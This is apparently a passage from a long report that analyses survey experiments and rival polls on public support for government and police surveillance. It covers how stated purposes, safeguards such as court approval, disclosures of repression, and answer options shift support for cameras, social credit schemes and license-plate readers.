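The 14-point difference is an emphasis effect that includes new information. Many respondents had probably never thought of cameras as an alternative to traffic stops, and it is reasonable to like cameras more after learning that they could replace some stops. The message also combines a purpose with something close to a safeguard, a promise to limit a power the police already have. People who distrust the police might welcome the cameras for this reason.

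Officials who state a purpose for monitoring also have to persuade people who suspect a different one. In *The end of speed traps and ticket quotas*, Ralph, Barajas and colleagues found that Americans who thought of speed cameras as a way to raise money were more likely to oppose them and to distrust the government. They point out that cameras are a poor source of revenue in the long term. The result is a correlation, so the suspicion may cause the opposition, or people who already dislike cameras may be more willing to believe that they are there to raise money.

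### Who runs the AI, and whom it watches

*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments to deal directly with AI. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they surveyed 4,198 Americans online. Each person read one of eight versions of a short account of a law enforcement agency considering an AI tool. The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The tool either predicted where crime was likely to occur, so that the agency could send officers there, or reviewed the agency's own cases for signs of officer misconduct. In half of the versions, the agency also admitted that it did not yet have the resources and expertise to make full use of the tool.

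Every version warned that researchers and non-profit organisations thought such systems might make errors and violate privacy. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, their support for the plan, their trust in the agency to use the tool responsibly, their willingness to pay more tax for it, and their willingness to share personal data to improve it.

Trust was 0.27 points higher, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, when the sheriff would run the tool than when the FBI would. People were also more willing to pay taxes (0.14 points) and share data (0.12 points) for the sheriff. About 42% of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed providing money and data, compared with 35% of those who read about the sheriff. Support for the plan itself differed by only 0.07 points, which could be due to chance. Average support was slightly below the middle of the scale for both agencies.

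Most of the preference for the sheriff came from Republicans, who trusted the sheriff about 0.6 points more than the FBI. Strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so respondents may have inferred something about politics as well as distance from the words "local sheriff".

The tool's purpose made no difference on average. Schiff and colleagues had expected people to prefer the tool that watched the police to the one that predicted crime among the public, but ratings of the two were almost identical on all four questions. Responses did differ by party, with Republicans relatively more supportive of predicting crime and Democrats of detecting police misconduct. Democrats were also more favourable than Republicans to both tools, although they felt less warmly towards the police.

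The researchers think this may mean that the public responds to AI in policing in the same way whatever its purpose, but other evidence suggests that purpose can matter. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 US survey on several surveillance technologies. More than 80% of respondents supported software that assesses risk in emergencies such as hurricanes. Fewer than 45% supported similar software to assess whether someone might commit a violent crime, and 36% supported it to assess whether someone might violate immigration law. Almost 70% supported tracking the phone of a person who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more people opposed than supported tracking phones at protests or polling places.

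These results are compatible if a purpose matters mainly when it is more popular than the alternative. Most people want help in a hurricane, while immigration enforcement divides them. Few people would reject outright either preventing crime or catching corrupt officers, so swapping one for the other may replace one set of supporters with another of similar size. This would also explain why crime-fighting drones did badly in the earlier drone surveys although the anti-terrorism purpose helped in Pew's. The earlier surveys compared crime-fighting drones with drones that sampled water, while Pew's compared the anti-terrorism purpose with no stated purpose.

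The admission that the agency lacked resources and expertise had no detectable effect either. This result is more worrying because an agency that doesn't understand its software is more likely to misuse it. The study was large enough to find an effect. For the FBI's tool, the 95% range runs from a loss of about 0.09 points of support to a gain of about 0.14, on a scale of 1 to 5. The admission was no more damaging for sheriffs, whose offices usually have fewer resources than the FBI.

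Participants may not have thought the admission important, or they may have read it as honesty. The agency also said it hoped to have the resources in future, which perhaps reassured them. Some may have missed the admission because it came at the very end of the account. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* warns that inattentive respondents can make the effect of a message look smaller than it is. Schiff and colleagues measured attention with two test questions and allowed for it in their analysis, but passing those tests does not prove that a person noticed the admission.

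In *Facial Recognition & Sponsorship*, a paper for a 2025 conference, Gunderson also varied the institution, along with the technology. Some Americans in the experiment read about police use of facial recognition and others about AI tools in general. The sponsor was either a local police chief or a private organisation. Facial recognition received more support than general AI tools, especially among white and Republican respondents. The sponsor made little difference.

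Gunderson found the first result surprising, because facial recognition is among the most controversial police technologies. The result fits the finding by Langer and colleagues that monitoring employees' calls seemed less fair under the name "artificial intelligence" than under some drier terms. But "facial recognition" also gives people a rough idea of what the tool does and suggests a purpose, finding a suspect, whereas "AI tools" could include anything from transcription to software that predicts who will commit a crime. People may have preferred the tool they could picture. A police force that switched from "AI" to "facial recognition" would be giving the public more information as well as a different name.

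### Gunshot detectors and crime centres

Messages might matter most for technologies that few people have heard of, such as gunshot detectors. ICJIA's *Police Technology*, a guide from a state agency in Illinois, describes these as networks of outdoor sound sensors that alert the police to the location of gunfire. Most people who know of them know them as ShotSpotter, the best-known brand. In a January 2022 survey by YouGov and Campaign Zero, a group that campaigns on policing, only about 11% of registered voters had heard a great deal about ShotSpotter, although about 100 US cities were using it or trying it out. As a safeguard, most wanted independent validation before the police used technology from outside suppliers.

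*Assessing Public Support of Gunshot Detection Technology Through a Framing Survey Experiment* (2025) tested whether messages about gunshot detectors can change support for them. The researchers pre-registered the experiment by recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to test many messages and report only the ones that worked.

Surveys give some idea of what people think before they hear such messages. Henning, Carmony and Peterson (2024), in *Public Support for Gunshot Detection Technology*, surveyed residents of Portland, Oregon, and found them evenly divided over the detectors. People who worried about gun violence or trusted the local police were more likely to support them. People who worried about privacy or already knew about the technology were more likely to oppose them, so a city can't assume that opposition comes from ignorance. Residents who knew about the detectors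 may have learned of them from critical news coverage, or people who distrusted the police may have read more about them.

Besides stating a system's purpose and safeguards, police forces often claim that it works. In *Does scientific research change minds?*, a survey experiment on policing, people who read favourable research findings became more positive about how well the police reduce crime and about body-worn cameras. Unfavourable findings had the opposite effect. So an appeal to evidence, unlike a pleasant name, can count against the police if the evidence is unfavourable.

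A real-time crime centre is harder to describe in a sentence than a gunshot detector because it combines many technologies. Przeszlowski, a criminologist who used to work inside the Miami Police Department, wrote in 2024 that these units typically watch live video around the clock and send information to officers. They may also use license-plate readers, drones, gunshot detectors, phone tracking, facial recognition and software that assesses people's behaviour. About 150 US police agencies had one. Przeszlowski also lists safeguards, including having people check the software's results, recording every search, and deleting most material on minor offences after 30 to 90 days.

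PERF (2026), a research organisation for police leaders, notes that some forces call their real-time crime centres real-time information centres or real-time intelligence centres. "Crime" suggests a purpose, while "information" only describes a very broad activity.

In *Public perceptions on police use of information technologies*, Przeszlowski and Guerette studied attitudes to such centres with a randomised vignette experiment, in which people read different versions of a short scenario. They also wrote police forces a short briefing on messaging, *How Police Messaging Shapes Public Support for Technology* (2026). The accuracy of police announcements matters partly because forces now receive research briefings on how to word them.

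An ordinary survey in Florida suggests that people judge a centre differently from its equipment. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said the local centre did not infringe on privacy, according to Florida State University's *Survey shows community support for Capital Region Real Time Crime Center*. But only 40% approved of facial recognition and 47% of closed-circuit cameras, compared with 80% for body-worn cameras. The comparison is loose, because people can dislike a technology for reasons other than privacy. Still, some residents must have accepted the centre while disapproving of tools inside it. The director of the research institute that studies the centre thinks films and television give people misconceptions about these tools. The centre's name and crime-fighting purpose may also have left some residents unaware of what it contains.

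### Is a safeguard worth more than a purpose?

These experiments used different scales, so the table also gives their effects in standard deviations, which measure how far people's answers typically lie from the average. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who say yes. The figures for data collection are based on an assumed overall support of about 28%, midway between the highest and lowest results.

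| What changed in the description | Compared with | Effect on support | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection has court approval | No mention of courts | +12 points | 0.27 |
| Data collection is for fighting terrorism | No stated purpose | +9 points | 0.20 |
| Traffic cameras reduce racial bias and police stops | How the cameras work | +14 points | 0.29 |
| Police AI detects officers' misconduct | Police AI predicts crime | None detected | About 0 |
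| Agency lacks expertise to use police AI fully | No mention of expertise | None detected | About 0 |
| Sheriff runs police AI | FBI runs it | +0.07 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.06 |

Only Pew's experiment measured the effects of a purpose and a safeguard on the same programme. Court approval raised support by 3 points more than the purpose did, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 6 points, so the experiment can't show which was more persuasive. The description with both was the most popular, which suggests that neither made the other redundant.

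Evidence on other safeguards is thinner. *Public Support for State Surveillance* (Ziller and Helbling, 2021) randomly varied descriptions of surveillance policies in Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Spain. People were willing to approve far-reaching measures, including facial recognition and motion detection, and support rose further when the measures were targeted. Limiting who is watched therefore seems to increase support, as a court's approval does. But support that is already high has less room to grow, so a safeguard might raise support less for a popular system than for an unpopular one, such as the collection of phone calls. *Costs, inconvenience, or civil rights?*, a pre-registered experiment with 5,000 people in Germany, also found a general willingness to accept far-reaching surveillance.

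*Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones* points out that the effects of particular legal and technical rules remain understudied. Court approval is also an unusually easy safeguard to understand, because the phrase is short and most people have some idea of what a judge does. A rule that limits which officers can search a database is less familiar, and the experiment on police AI shows that people can fail to respond even to a plain statement that an agency isn't ready. It would therefore be unwise to assume that other safeguards would have the same 12-point effect as court approval.

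Purposes have a practical advantage over safeguards because they fit into a name, as "public safety network" and "crime centre" show. Hardly any monitoring system has a name that shows whether a judge must approve a search. Officials who want credit for a safeguard usually have to explain it in a separate sentence, and residents who hear only the name won't learn about it.

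## Experiments that reveal what a system does or add the opposing view

Several experiments, most of them in China, have tested how support for a monitoring system changes when residents learn something that officials left out of its name and announcements, such as that the police have used it against protesters. None of them varied the system's name, so they show only how much support based on a favourable account remains after such news. A favourable name would probably lose some of its influence too, since euphemisms had less effect on people who read a detailed description of the act they referred to.

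### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a collection of national and local schemes that record people's conduct and reward or punish them for it. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University, reports that 43 city governments had trial schemes by 2018. Local officials keep a "redlist" of people who earn rewards and a "blacklist" of people who may lose access to trains, hotels, good schools, government jobs or loans. Most schemes only share records between agencies and make little use of advanced algorithms. The schemes of at least 10 local governments include rules for punishing petitioners and protesters.

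Surveys find that almost 80% of Chinese citizens support the country's social credit system. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) suspected that many supporters had never heard of its use against critics. In 2019 they ran an experiment with 750 students at three elite Chinese universities. One group read about the system's role in keeping social order, with the example of a drunk driver who was punished after causing an accident. Another read about its role in political repression, with the example of a citizen who was punished for criticising the government. A third group read both accounts, and a control group read neither.

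Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while learning about social order did not raise it. The students who read about the punished critic still supported the system on average.

*Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of an unfavourable account depends on what the system monitors. In the experiment, 1,600 people in China read either a Western or a Chinese account of the system and were told that it monitored either financial or social behaviour. The Western account was associated with lower support only among people who thought the system monitored social behaviour. Warnings about repression may seem far-fetched when the system only tracks unpaid loans. If so, the word "credit" could make people less receptive to criticism by making them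 think of banks, although this experiment did not test the word. That effect would weaken as the schemes spread from debts to general conduct.

### Why the favourable account added nothing

The students may already have known the favourable account of social credit. Xu, Kostka and Cao read 646 reports on the system from China's three most important state media outlets. Only 2.8% of the reports, about 18, contained anything negative, and only one sentence in one article touched on possible political repression. The drunk driver therefore illustrated a familiar claim, but the punished critic told many students something new. Support also fell more among students who got their information only from state media, as one would expect if surprise caused the effect.

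Another possibility is that people give more weight to bad news than to good, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias. The student experiment can't rule this out, because its good news was old and its bad news was new. Support also started at 7.5, which left it more room to fall than to rise.

An experiment in Russia produced a similar pattern. For *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) telephoned 2,462 Russians in October 2022 and described a "unified state digital archive" that would make government more efficient. The archive would also combine citizens' data with sources such as street cameras to "find and prosecute those who violate law and order". When the interviewer gave no further detail, 70.1% approved. When the interviewer added that a person who broke a playground bench could be banned from public transport,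 67.3% approved. When the example was a person who took part in an unauthorised protest, only 45.9% approved.

The example of the broken bench may not have increased support because the description had already presented law and order as a benefit, which fits the idea that familiar good news has little effect. But the example was also a weak argument for the archive, since some people may think a transport ban is too harsh a penalty for breaking a bench.

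Some favourable messages do raise support, which is better evidence against a general negativity bias. Karpa's *Algorithmic Governance, Institutional Gaps, and Political Control in Central Asia* reports a March 2025 experiment with 3,124 people in Kazakhstan on systems such as facial recognition and automated decision-making. About 78% of the control group approved of the systems. Support rose further when they were presented as a remedy for corruption or radicalisation, but changed little when they were presented as a remedy for insecurity, distrust or epidemics. Nearly 90% of respondents thought corruption was a major problem, so a stated purpose may persuade people when it addresses something they badly want fixed.

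*Political Persuasion in the Information Age* describes an experiment in which Chinese participants watched online videos about a law. Supportive videos reduced the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, and critical videos increased it by 6.6 points. The starting share was about 11%, so it had less room to fall than to rise. Measured as odds, the two effects were about equally large. The law may not have been about monitoring, but the result shows that favourable messages can work in China. Familiarity is therefore the likelier explanation of the social credit result, though negativity bias may have contributed.

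These effects are easy to misread because researchers report them in different units. In Russia, the protest example reduced the share of people who approved by 24 percentage points, but it reduced the average rating on a four-point scale by only about 9%. Many people seem to have moved a single step, from "would rather approve" to "would rather not approve". The 12% fall among Chinese students was also in an average rating, so it may be no smaller than the Russian effect.

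### Cameras, phones and feelings

*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) gave everyone a favourable account of surveillance and then told some people more, whereas the social credit experiment compared people who had read a favourable account with people who had read an unfavourable one. The study surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them under 40, in spring 2023. All of them read that cameras helped to catch criminals and that digital tracking had helped to control the pandemic. One group also read that the state could collect and analyse citizens' daily activities. Another read that the state had used these tools against people it saw as threats, with examples that state media had reported, such as local officials using pandemic health codes to stop people from travelling to withdraw money from their bank accounts. A further group read both.

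The table shows average support for four kinds of monitoring on a scale from 1 to 4. It also shows how much lower support was among people who read both additions than among those who read only about the benefits. The standard deviations in the last column are estimates based on the margins of error that Chen and Zhan published.

| Kind of monitoring | Average support (1–4) | Fall after both additions | Fall in standard deviations |
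|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Tracking phones' locations | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Analysing messages, searches and other phone use | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

People thus became less supportive even though they had just read about the benefits. Chen and Zhan conclude that the news reduced support more for the more intrusive measures. After they adjusted for personal traits, the falls ranged from 4% for street cameras to 12.6% for analysing phone use. But the second percentage is large partly because it is a share of a lower starting level of support. Measured in standard deviations, phone-use analysis lost only slightly more support than street cameras. Location tracking lost the most, perhaps because people remembered how officials had used it to restrict their movements during the pandemic.

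The kind of monitoring affected support much more than the additional information did. Support for analysing phone use was more than a point lower than support for street cameras, whereas none of the additions lowered support by as much as a third of a point. The survey introduced all four measures as "big data management approaches", but it also described what each one would collect. Despite the vague label, people evidently still distinguished between street cameras and somebody reading their messages.

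In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka studied how people feel when they learn about state surveillance. In the summer of 2023, they gave 4,507 people in China a story about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In one version, Xiao Zhang learned from a friend that cameras in public places captured everyone's faces and movements. In another, Xiao Zhang discovered that the authorities were recording his or her own payments, journeys and chats. Some versions also mentioned censorship, and a control version mentioned neither surveillance nor censorship. Participants rated how strongly they would feel ten emotions in Xiao Zhang's position.

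Happiness fell in all eight versions that mentioned surveillance or censorship, and the feeling of security fell significantly in five. Anger, fear and other negative feelings rose significantly in only three, all involving surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang personally. Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of positive feelings accounted for 40% to 80% of the change in attitudes, and the rise in negative feelings for 3% to 10%. These shares are less certain than the effects of the stories, because the researchers could randomly assign stories but not feelings. People who already disliked surveillance may have reported less happiness for that reason.

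If the estimate is roughly right, people can turn against a monitoring system simply because it no longer makes them feel safe, even if they don't become angry or afraid. A name such as "public safety network" offers the feeling of security that the news took away. However, surveillance of everybody had weaker effects than surveillance of one person. Several people Guo and Kostka interviewed also barely noticed public cameras, and one saw no difference between being watched by cameras and by strangers on the street.

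Xu (2019) argues in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* that digital surveillance harms trust between people, and trust in the government, less than human informers do, because nobody has to intrude in person. An experiment with over 500 Chinese students supported this. People may therefore tolerate a digital system for years until somebody shows them a person it has harmed.

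### Can researchers trust answers from an authoritarian country?

People living under an authoritarian government may praise its monitoring systems because they fear that officials will see their answers. *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), from the German think tank MERICS, warns that it is difficult to get an objective view of Chinese opinion on such subjects. But high approval could also be sincere. In a survey described by Good Authority, a political science website, 76% of Chinese respondents said a general lack of trust was a problem in their society, and they saw social credit as a way to punish con artists and negligent firms.

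Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, measured how fear affects survey answers in Kazakhstan. Before 5,025 people answered political questions, some read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online, and others read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. The reminder lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by about 3 percentage points. The promise of confidentiality made no detectable difference, so researchers can't assume that an anonymous survey makes people feel safe. The drop after the reminder was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among others. The people most likely to know about abuses may therefore be the most likely to skip sensitive questions, which would make the public look more supportive than it is.

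Karpa's measure counts unanswered questions, so it misses people who answer but lie. Guo and Kostka came closer to detecting lies by asking participants about digital control both as if they were Xiao Zhang and in their own lives. Answers about real life were 4.9% more favourable. The stories clearly changed the attitudes participants expressed as Xiao Zhang, but most of their effects on attitudes to real policies were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants may have been afraid to criticise the real government, or persuaded themselves that its policies were acceptable. Some may have honestly believed that the authorities watched them less closely than they watched Xiao Zhang. Guo and Kostka cite other research, using methods that hide individual answers, which suggests that people in such countries overstate their support for the government by 4% to 28%.

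An experiment can give a useful result even if everybody exaggerates their support. If fear adds one point to every rating, the difference between the groups stays the same. The difference would be wrong only if the message changed how afraid people were. The repression messages could easily do this, because participants were reminded that the state punishes its critics and then gave their opinion of the state's own system. Some may have hidden their disapproval, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. The true effect could also be smaller, if participants guessed that the researchers hoped for criticism.

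Chen and Zhan tried to account for fear by comparing how often each person avoided sensitive and ordinary questions. Their results barely changed, although this check also misses people who lie. On balance, the finding that news of repression reduces support is more trustworthy than the finding that 80% of Chinese citizens approve of social credit. Similar results in freer countries strengthen the finding about repression. Karpa and Rochlitz repeated their experiment online with 1,000 people each in Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States, and the protest example significantly reduced support in every country except the United States.

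### Awareness without sympathy

The American exception matters because the United States had already been through a large real-world test. Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor behind the 2013 leaks, hoped that people would oppose the government's surveillance once they knew about it. Immediately after the leaks, Pew Research Center found that 49% of Americans thought the disclosure served the public interest and 44% thought it harmed it. Disapproval of the programme grew only somewhat, according to the Benton Institute's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks*.

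In *Testing Snowden's Hypothesis*, Valentino, Neuner and colleagues (2020) examined whether knowing about government surveillance is enough to make people oppose it. Their nationally representative survey found that Americans knew more about surveillance than many observers assumed, but that this knowledge had little relationship to support. Empathy for groups other than their own predicted people's views much better, and those with more of it were more opposed. In two experiments, information about actual surveillance practices did not increase opposition, but empathy for other groups did. Valentino and colleagues suspect that most citizens expect the government to watch other people.

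This seems to contradict the experiments in which information reduced support. One difference is that the Chinese students and Russian respondents read about someone who faced punishment for criticism or protest, so they learned who might suffer as well as what the system did. Chen and Zhan's separate messages provide weak evidence that this difference matters. For street cameras, telling people that the state collected data lowered support by 0.05 points, which could be due to chance, while telling them that it used the tools against particular people lowered support by 0.11. The gap between these two effects could also be due to chance.

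Americans may also have responded less because the surveillance was already well known, just as the official account of social credit was already familiar in China. Some people also approve of the punishment. Karpa and Rochlitz found that Americans aged 60 or over viewed the archive more favourably when they heard that the government could use it against protesters. A campaigner who reveals that a "public safety network" scans every face may therefore change few minds unless people also learn whom it has harmed and care about them.

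### Competing arguments and fading effects

Officials can answer an unwelcome revelation by repeating the system's benefits. None of these experiments staged a real debate, but Karpa and Rochlitz came close with a version that mentioned both the broken bench and the unauthorised protest. In Russia, 59.6% of people shown this version approved of the archive, compared with 45.9% when the protest was the only example and 70.1% when there were no examples. Adding the broken bench recovered more than half of the lost support, even though the archive had the same power over protesters. Karpa and Rochlitz suggest that the bench example reassured people that the archive was not mainly for political repression.

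In the other four countries, the version with both examples had no detectable effect on support. Each version had only about 250 respondents per country, so the study could have missed a moderate fall. Still, the results suggest that a government can soften a damaging disclosure, without denying it, by also mentioning an ordinary crime.

In Kazakhstan, telling people that the state could use monitoring systems against protesters or journalists reduced support by 5.9 percentage points overall. But support rose by about half a point on a four-point scale among residents of the two largest cities when the message mentioned both repression and fighting corruption. They may have pictured corrupt officials as the targets. Researchers who examine many subgroups will find some surprising results by chance, so this finding needs to be replicated.

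The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competition between arguments more directly in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They showed people one or more arguments about limits on urban growth or an extremist group's right to hold a rally, after asking other people to rate each argument's strength. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it, and competition changed the effects of arguments without eliminating them. Repeating a weak slogan more often would therefore not necessarily make it beat a strong objection.

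Their *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) examined how people respond when they hear the two sides at different times. One of its experiments concerned the Patriot Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. When days or weeks separated the opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the earlier one's effect had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to keep their original opinion.

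The effect of a disclosure on a vote could therefore depend on timing. Suppose a city announces a "public safety network" in January and a newspaper reveals in March that the police used it to identify protesters. A vote the following week would probably go worse for the network than a vote in the summer, after the city had spent months advertising its successes. Survey experiments usually measure opinion within minutes of a single message, so they capture the effect near its peak, before anyone has contradicted the message. The effects of the revelations in China and of court approval in Pew's experiment on data collection might have been smaller if measured a month later.

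One-time experiments can also understate an influence that has been at work for years. Favourable information did not raise the Chinese students' support, but state media may already have persuaded them, and the experiment could measure only what one more favourable message added. A separate nationwide survey of 2,028 internet users found more support for social credit among people who had learned of it from state media, though these people may have differed in other ways. Experiments on official names have the same problem. Unlike an argument in a leaflet, a name comes up whenever anyone mentions the system, and the repetition may keep its effect from fading.

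A better experiment would randomly vary both the name and the disclosure, let officials reply in some versions, and question the same people again a month later. It would need a large sample. If a favourable name adds 10 percentage points of support, and researchers want to know whether a disclosure halves that advantage, they would have to compare two names, each with and without the disclosure. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the change in that advantage would be nearly 9 points, too wide to detect a 5-point reduction. Shrinking the margin to 5 points would take about 1,540 people per group, or more than 6,000 in all, before anyone dropped out of the second interview.

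## Rival polls on the same system

When rival organisations poll the public about a monitoring power, each chooses its own name for it, along with the facts, purposes and answer options to include. Respondents also draw on recent news. Rival polls therefore resemble real political argument more than experiments do, because officials and campaigners also combine names with facts. But nobody can attribute a gap between two such polls to the name alone. Americans' support for license-plate readers ranged from about 30% to 78% across surveys in 2026, and most of that range seems to come from differences in the answer options.

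### License-plate readers in 2026

A license-plate reader photographs every plate that passes it. Seets (2026) explains in *What We Know* that a network of readers with the right software can reconstruct where a vehicle has been over days or weeks. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, is the leading supplier and has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States. The company estimates that its cameras helped with over a million police investigations in 2025.

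In August 2026, American newspapers reported that police officers had used the cameras to spy on former partners. At least three arrests and one dismissal followed an investigation by *USA Today*, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*. Other stories described searches for women who had travelled to get abortions.

Hanwha Vision, a company that sells video surveillance, had surveyed Americans about plate readers in April, before those reports. *Public aid or public worry?* (Yu, 2026) gives the company's account of the results. The National Policing Institute (NPI), a research organisation, published a survey, *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, in September. In *What the Flock?* (2026), Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages, reported a poll from the same month.

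In October, a Rutgers-Eagleton university poll asked people in New Jersey about the readers. New Jersey Globe (2026) reported its main result, and News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026) gave the sample size. The table also includes a poll on ordinary street cameras in Seattle. Two business groups released it, and FOX 13 Seattle's *New poll reveals major support for CCTV cameras in Seattle* (2026) described it.

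| Source | Sponsor | Date (2026) | Sample | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | Hanwha Vision | 9 April | 1,000 US adults | License-plate readers, with "strict rules" as a possible condition | 43.1% support outright, 34.8% support with strict rules |
| FOX 13 Seattle | Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce and Challenge Seattle | 10–13 August | 500 registered Seattle voters | Police cameras in public spaces after a 911 call | 75% support |
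| NPI | National Policing Institute | Published in September | 1,435 US adults | Police use of automated license plate readers in the respondent's community | 34.6% support, 54.4% oppose |
| Navigator Research | Navigator Research | 10–14 September | 1,000 registered US voters | Police departments' use of "Flock cameras" | About 30% support, 53% oppose |
| New Jersey Globe | Rutgers-Eagleton | Published 28 October | 1,400 people in New Jersey | Police use of automated license plate readers in the respondent's community | 50% oppose |

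NPI used the technical term, "license plate reader", and Navigator used the brand name, "Flock", but opposition differed by only about 1 point, with a margin of error of about 4. If the brand name were much more damaging, Navigator should have found clearly more opposition.

The agreement could be partly luck, though. NPI surveyed all adults, while Navigator surveyed only registered voters. In NPI's poll, 67.6% of people aged 25 to 34 were opposed, compared with 40.6% of those aged 65 and over. Navigator found a much smaller gap, with 57% of those under 35 opposed and 50% of those aged 55 and over. The age bands don't match exactly, but the polls may have reached rather different people, or the brand name may have put off older people in particular.

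An earlier pair of questions also suggests that a provocative name can make little difference when the purpose stays the same. In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 US adults about local governments sharing license plate data with "federal agencies for the purpose of immigration enforcement". A second question that day, with the same number of respondents, named Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and asked about using the data "to track undocumented immigrants". The share of respondents choosing each answer differed by at most 2 percentage points between the questions. But if the same people answered both, some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent.

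### What counts as support

Hanwha's headline figure of 77.9% support is more than double NPI's. It combines the 43.1% who supported plate readers outright with the 34.8% who supported them only with strict rules. Someone who wants strict rules but doubts that the local police follow any could choose the conditional answer in Hanwha's poll and "oppose" in a poll without that option. If everyone who chose the conditional answer had answered "oppose" instead, about 57% of Hanwha's sample would have been opposed or undecided, compared with 65% of NPI's. The answer options could therefore account for most of the gap.

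Timing could explain the rest. Hanwha's survey came four months before the August reports of misuse, although plate readers were already controversial. Spokane County had switched off nearly 100 cameras in April because of a new privacy law in Washington state. *Community Support for License Plate Recognition* (Merola, Lum and colleagues, 2014) found substantial support for many uses of the technology among 457 residents, who knew little about it. Support may well have fallen as people learned more, but no single survey asked the same question throughout.

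A sponsor can also use conditional answers to make the public seem more cautious. In October 2026, The Highland County Press' *Poll* reported, under a headline about the need for limits, that most registered voters wanted plate readers only for serious crimes and emergencies, or with limits to protect privacy. Hanwha could have used similar answers to report majority support, because people who accept the cameras with limits can be counted both as supporting them and as wanting limits.

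Adjectives can also affect support. LiveView Technologies, which sells security cameras, commissioned a Harris Poll of 2,089 adults. According to KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*, the company's report concluded that the public endorses "targeted" technology but opposes "unchecked, indiscriminate surveillance". Few people would endorse anything described as "unchecked" and "indiscriminate". A license plate reader is both targeted and indiscriminate, since it records every passing car so that police can look for a few of them. A council can therefore learn little from the poll about whether residents would accept one.

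Surveys agree more closely about some specific uses of plate readers than about plate readers in general. In Hanwha's survey, 80.8% approved of using the readers to find missing or abducted children, and in NPI's, 88.3% found this acceptable. The gap is less than 8 points, compared with 43 points between the two headline figures for support. NPI's figure is higher even though it came out after the reports of misuse, so those reports don't seem to have turned people against this use.

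The polls don't agree on every use. Only 17.2% of Hanwha's sample would give immigration agencies access to the data. When YouGov asked in 2025 about sharing data with federal agencies, 40% chose one of the first two of five answers, which would mean support if the answers were in YouGov's usual order. The questions differed in form, and immigration enforcement became more controversial over those months. The polls may agree about missing children mainly because hardly anyone objects to using the system to find them.

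### Opposed, but in favour of keeping them

Police1's *Survey* (2026) reported that 54.4% of respondents to NPI's survey opposed police use of plate readers in their community, yet nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. Since only 45.6% supported the readers or were undecided, at least 14% of all respondents, or about a quarter of the opponents, must have opposed the readers and also wanted to keep existing programmes.

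These answers may be consistent, because people can oppose how the police use the cameras now without wanting to end the programme. They may have hoped for better rules, since 41.8% of the sample chose independent audits as the measure that would most increase their confidence. The result also fits the contrast Pew found in 2013 between proposed and existing data collection. Similarly, CivicScience (2026) found that, among people with an opinion, 43% supported cancelling contracts entirely over privacy concerns, while 52% supported requiring a case number for every search.

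Police1, a news site for police officers, put the 60% in its headline and mentioned "broader opposition" after it. NPI's own page opens with the 54.4%. Both are accurate, but each on its own gives quite a different impression of public opinion. Journalists also used very different words for similar numbers. The New Jersey reports described residents as "split" when 50% were opposed, whereas TechRadar wrote that "most Americans" opposed the cameras, based on a survey in which 47% did.

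NPI concludes that messages do not change people's views of plate readers but that better governance does. It bases the claim about messages on the finding that accurate, one-sided arguments shifted policy preferences by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3 in the other. If a third of the sample read each argument and a third read neither, the margin of error on each shift would be about 6 points. NPI could therefore have missed a real effect as large as the 9 points Pew found for an anti-terrorism purpose.

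The evidence for the second half is of a different kind, because it relies on people predicting their own reactions. NPI asked people to pick the safeguards they wanted and then asked whether these would increase their support, and 57.5% said yes. But people are bad at predicting how they would react to a change, and it would be odd to pick a safeguard and then say it would make no difference. The survey shows that people want audits and public reporting, but not that a police force would gain much support by introducing them, let alone that safeguards are more persuasive than arguments.

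### Seattle's cameras after a 911 call

The Seattle poll was about cameras that, according to its question, "do not use facial recognition technology or AI", so its 75% result is not evidence about plate readers, although it came out during the same national argument. The poll is useful here because Barnett (2026) printed the whole question in *As Business-Backed Poll Says Most Support Police Surveillance Cameras*.

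The question began by explaining that the police sometimes use cameras in "designated public spaces after a 911 call", and that civilian employees watch them. It then gave supporters' claims that the cameras had helped catch violent suspects and reduce crime. It gave opponents' view in one sentence, that "this kind of surveillance infringes on civil liberties and invades privacy". Finally, it asked whether people supported using cameras after a 911 call to assist in an active investigation.

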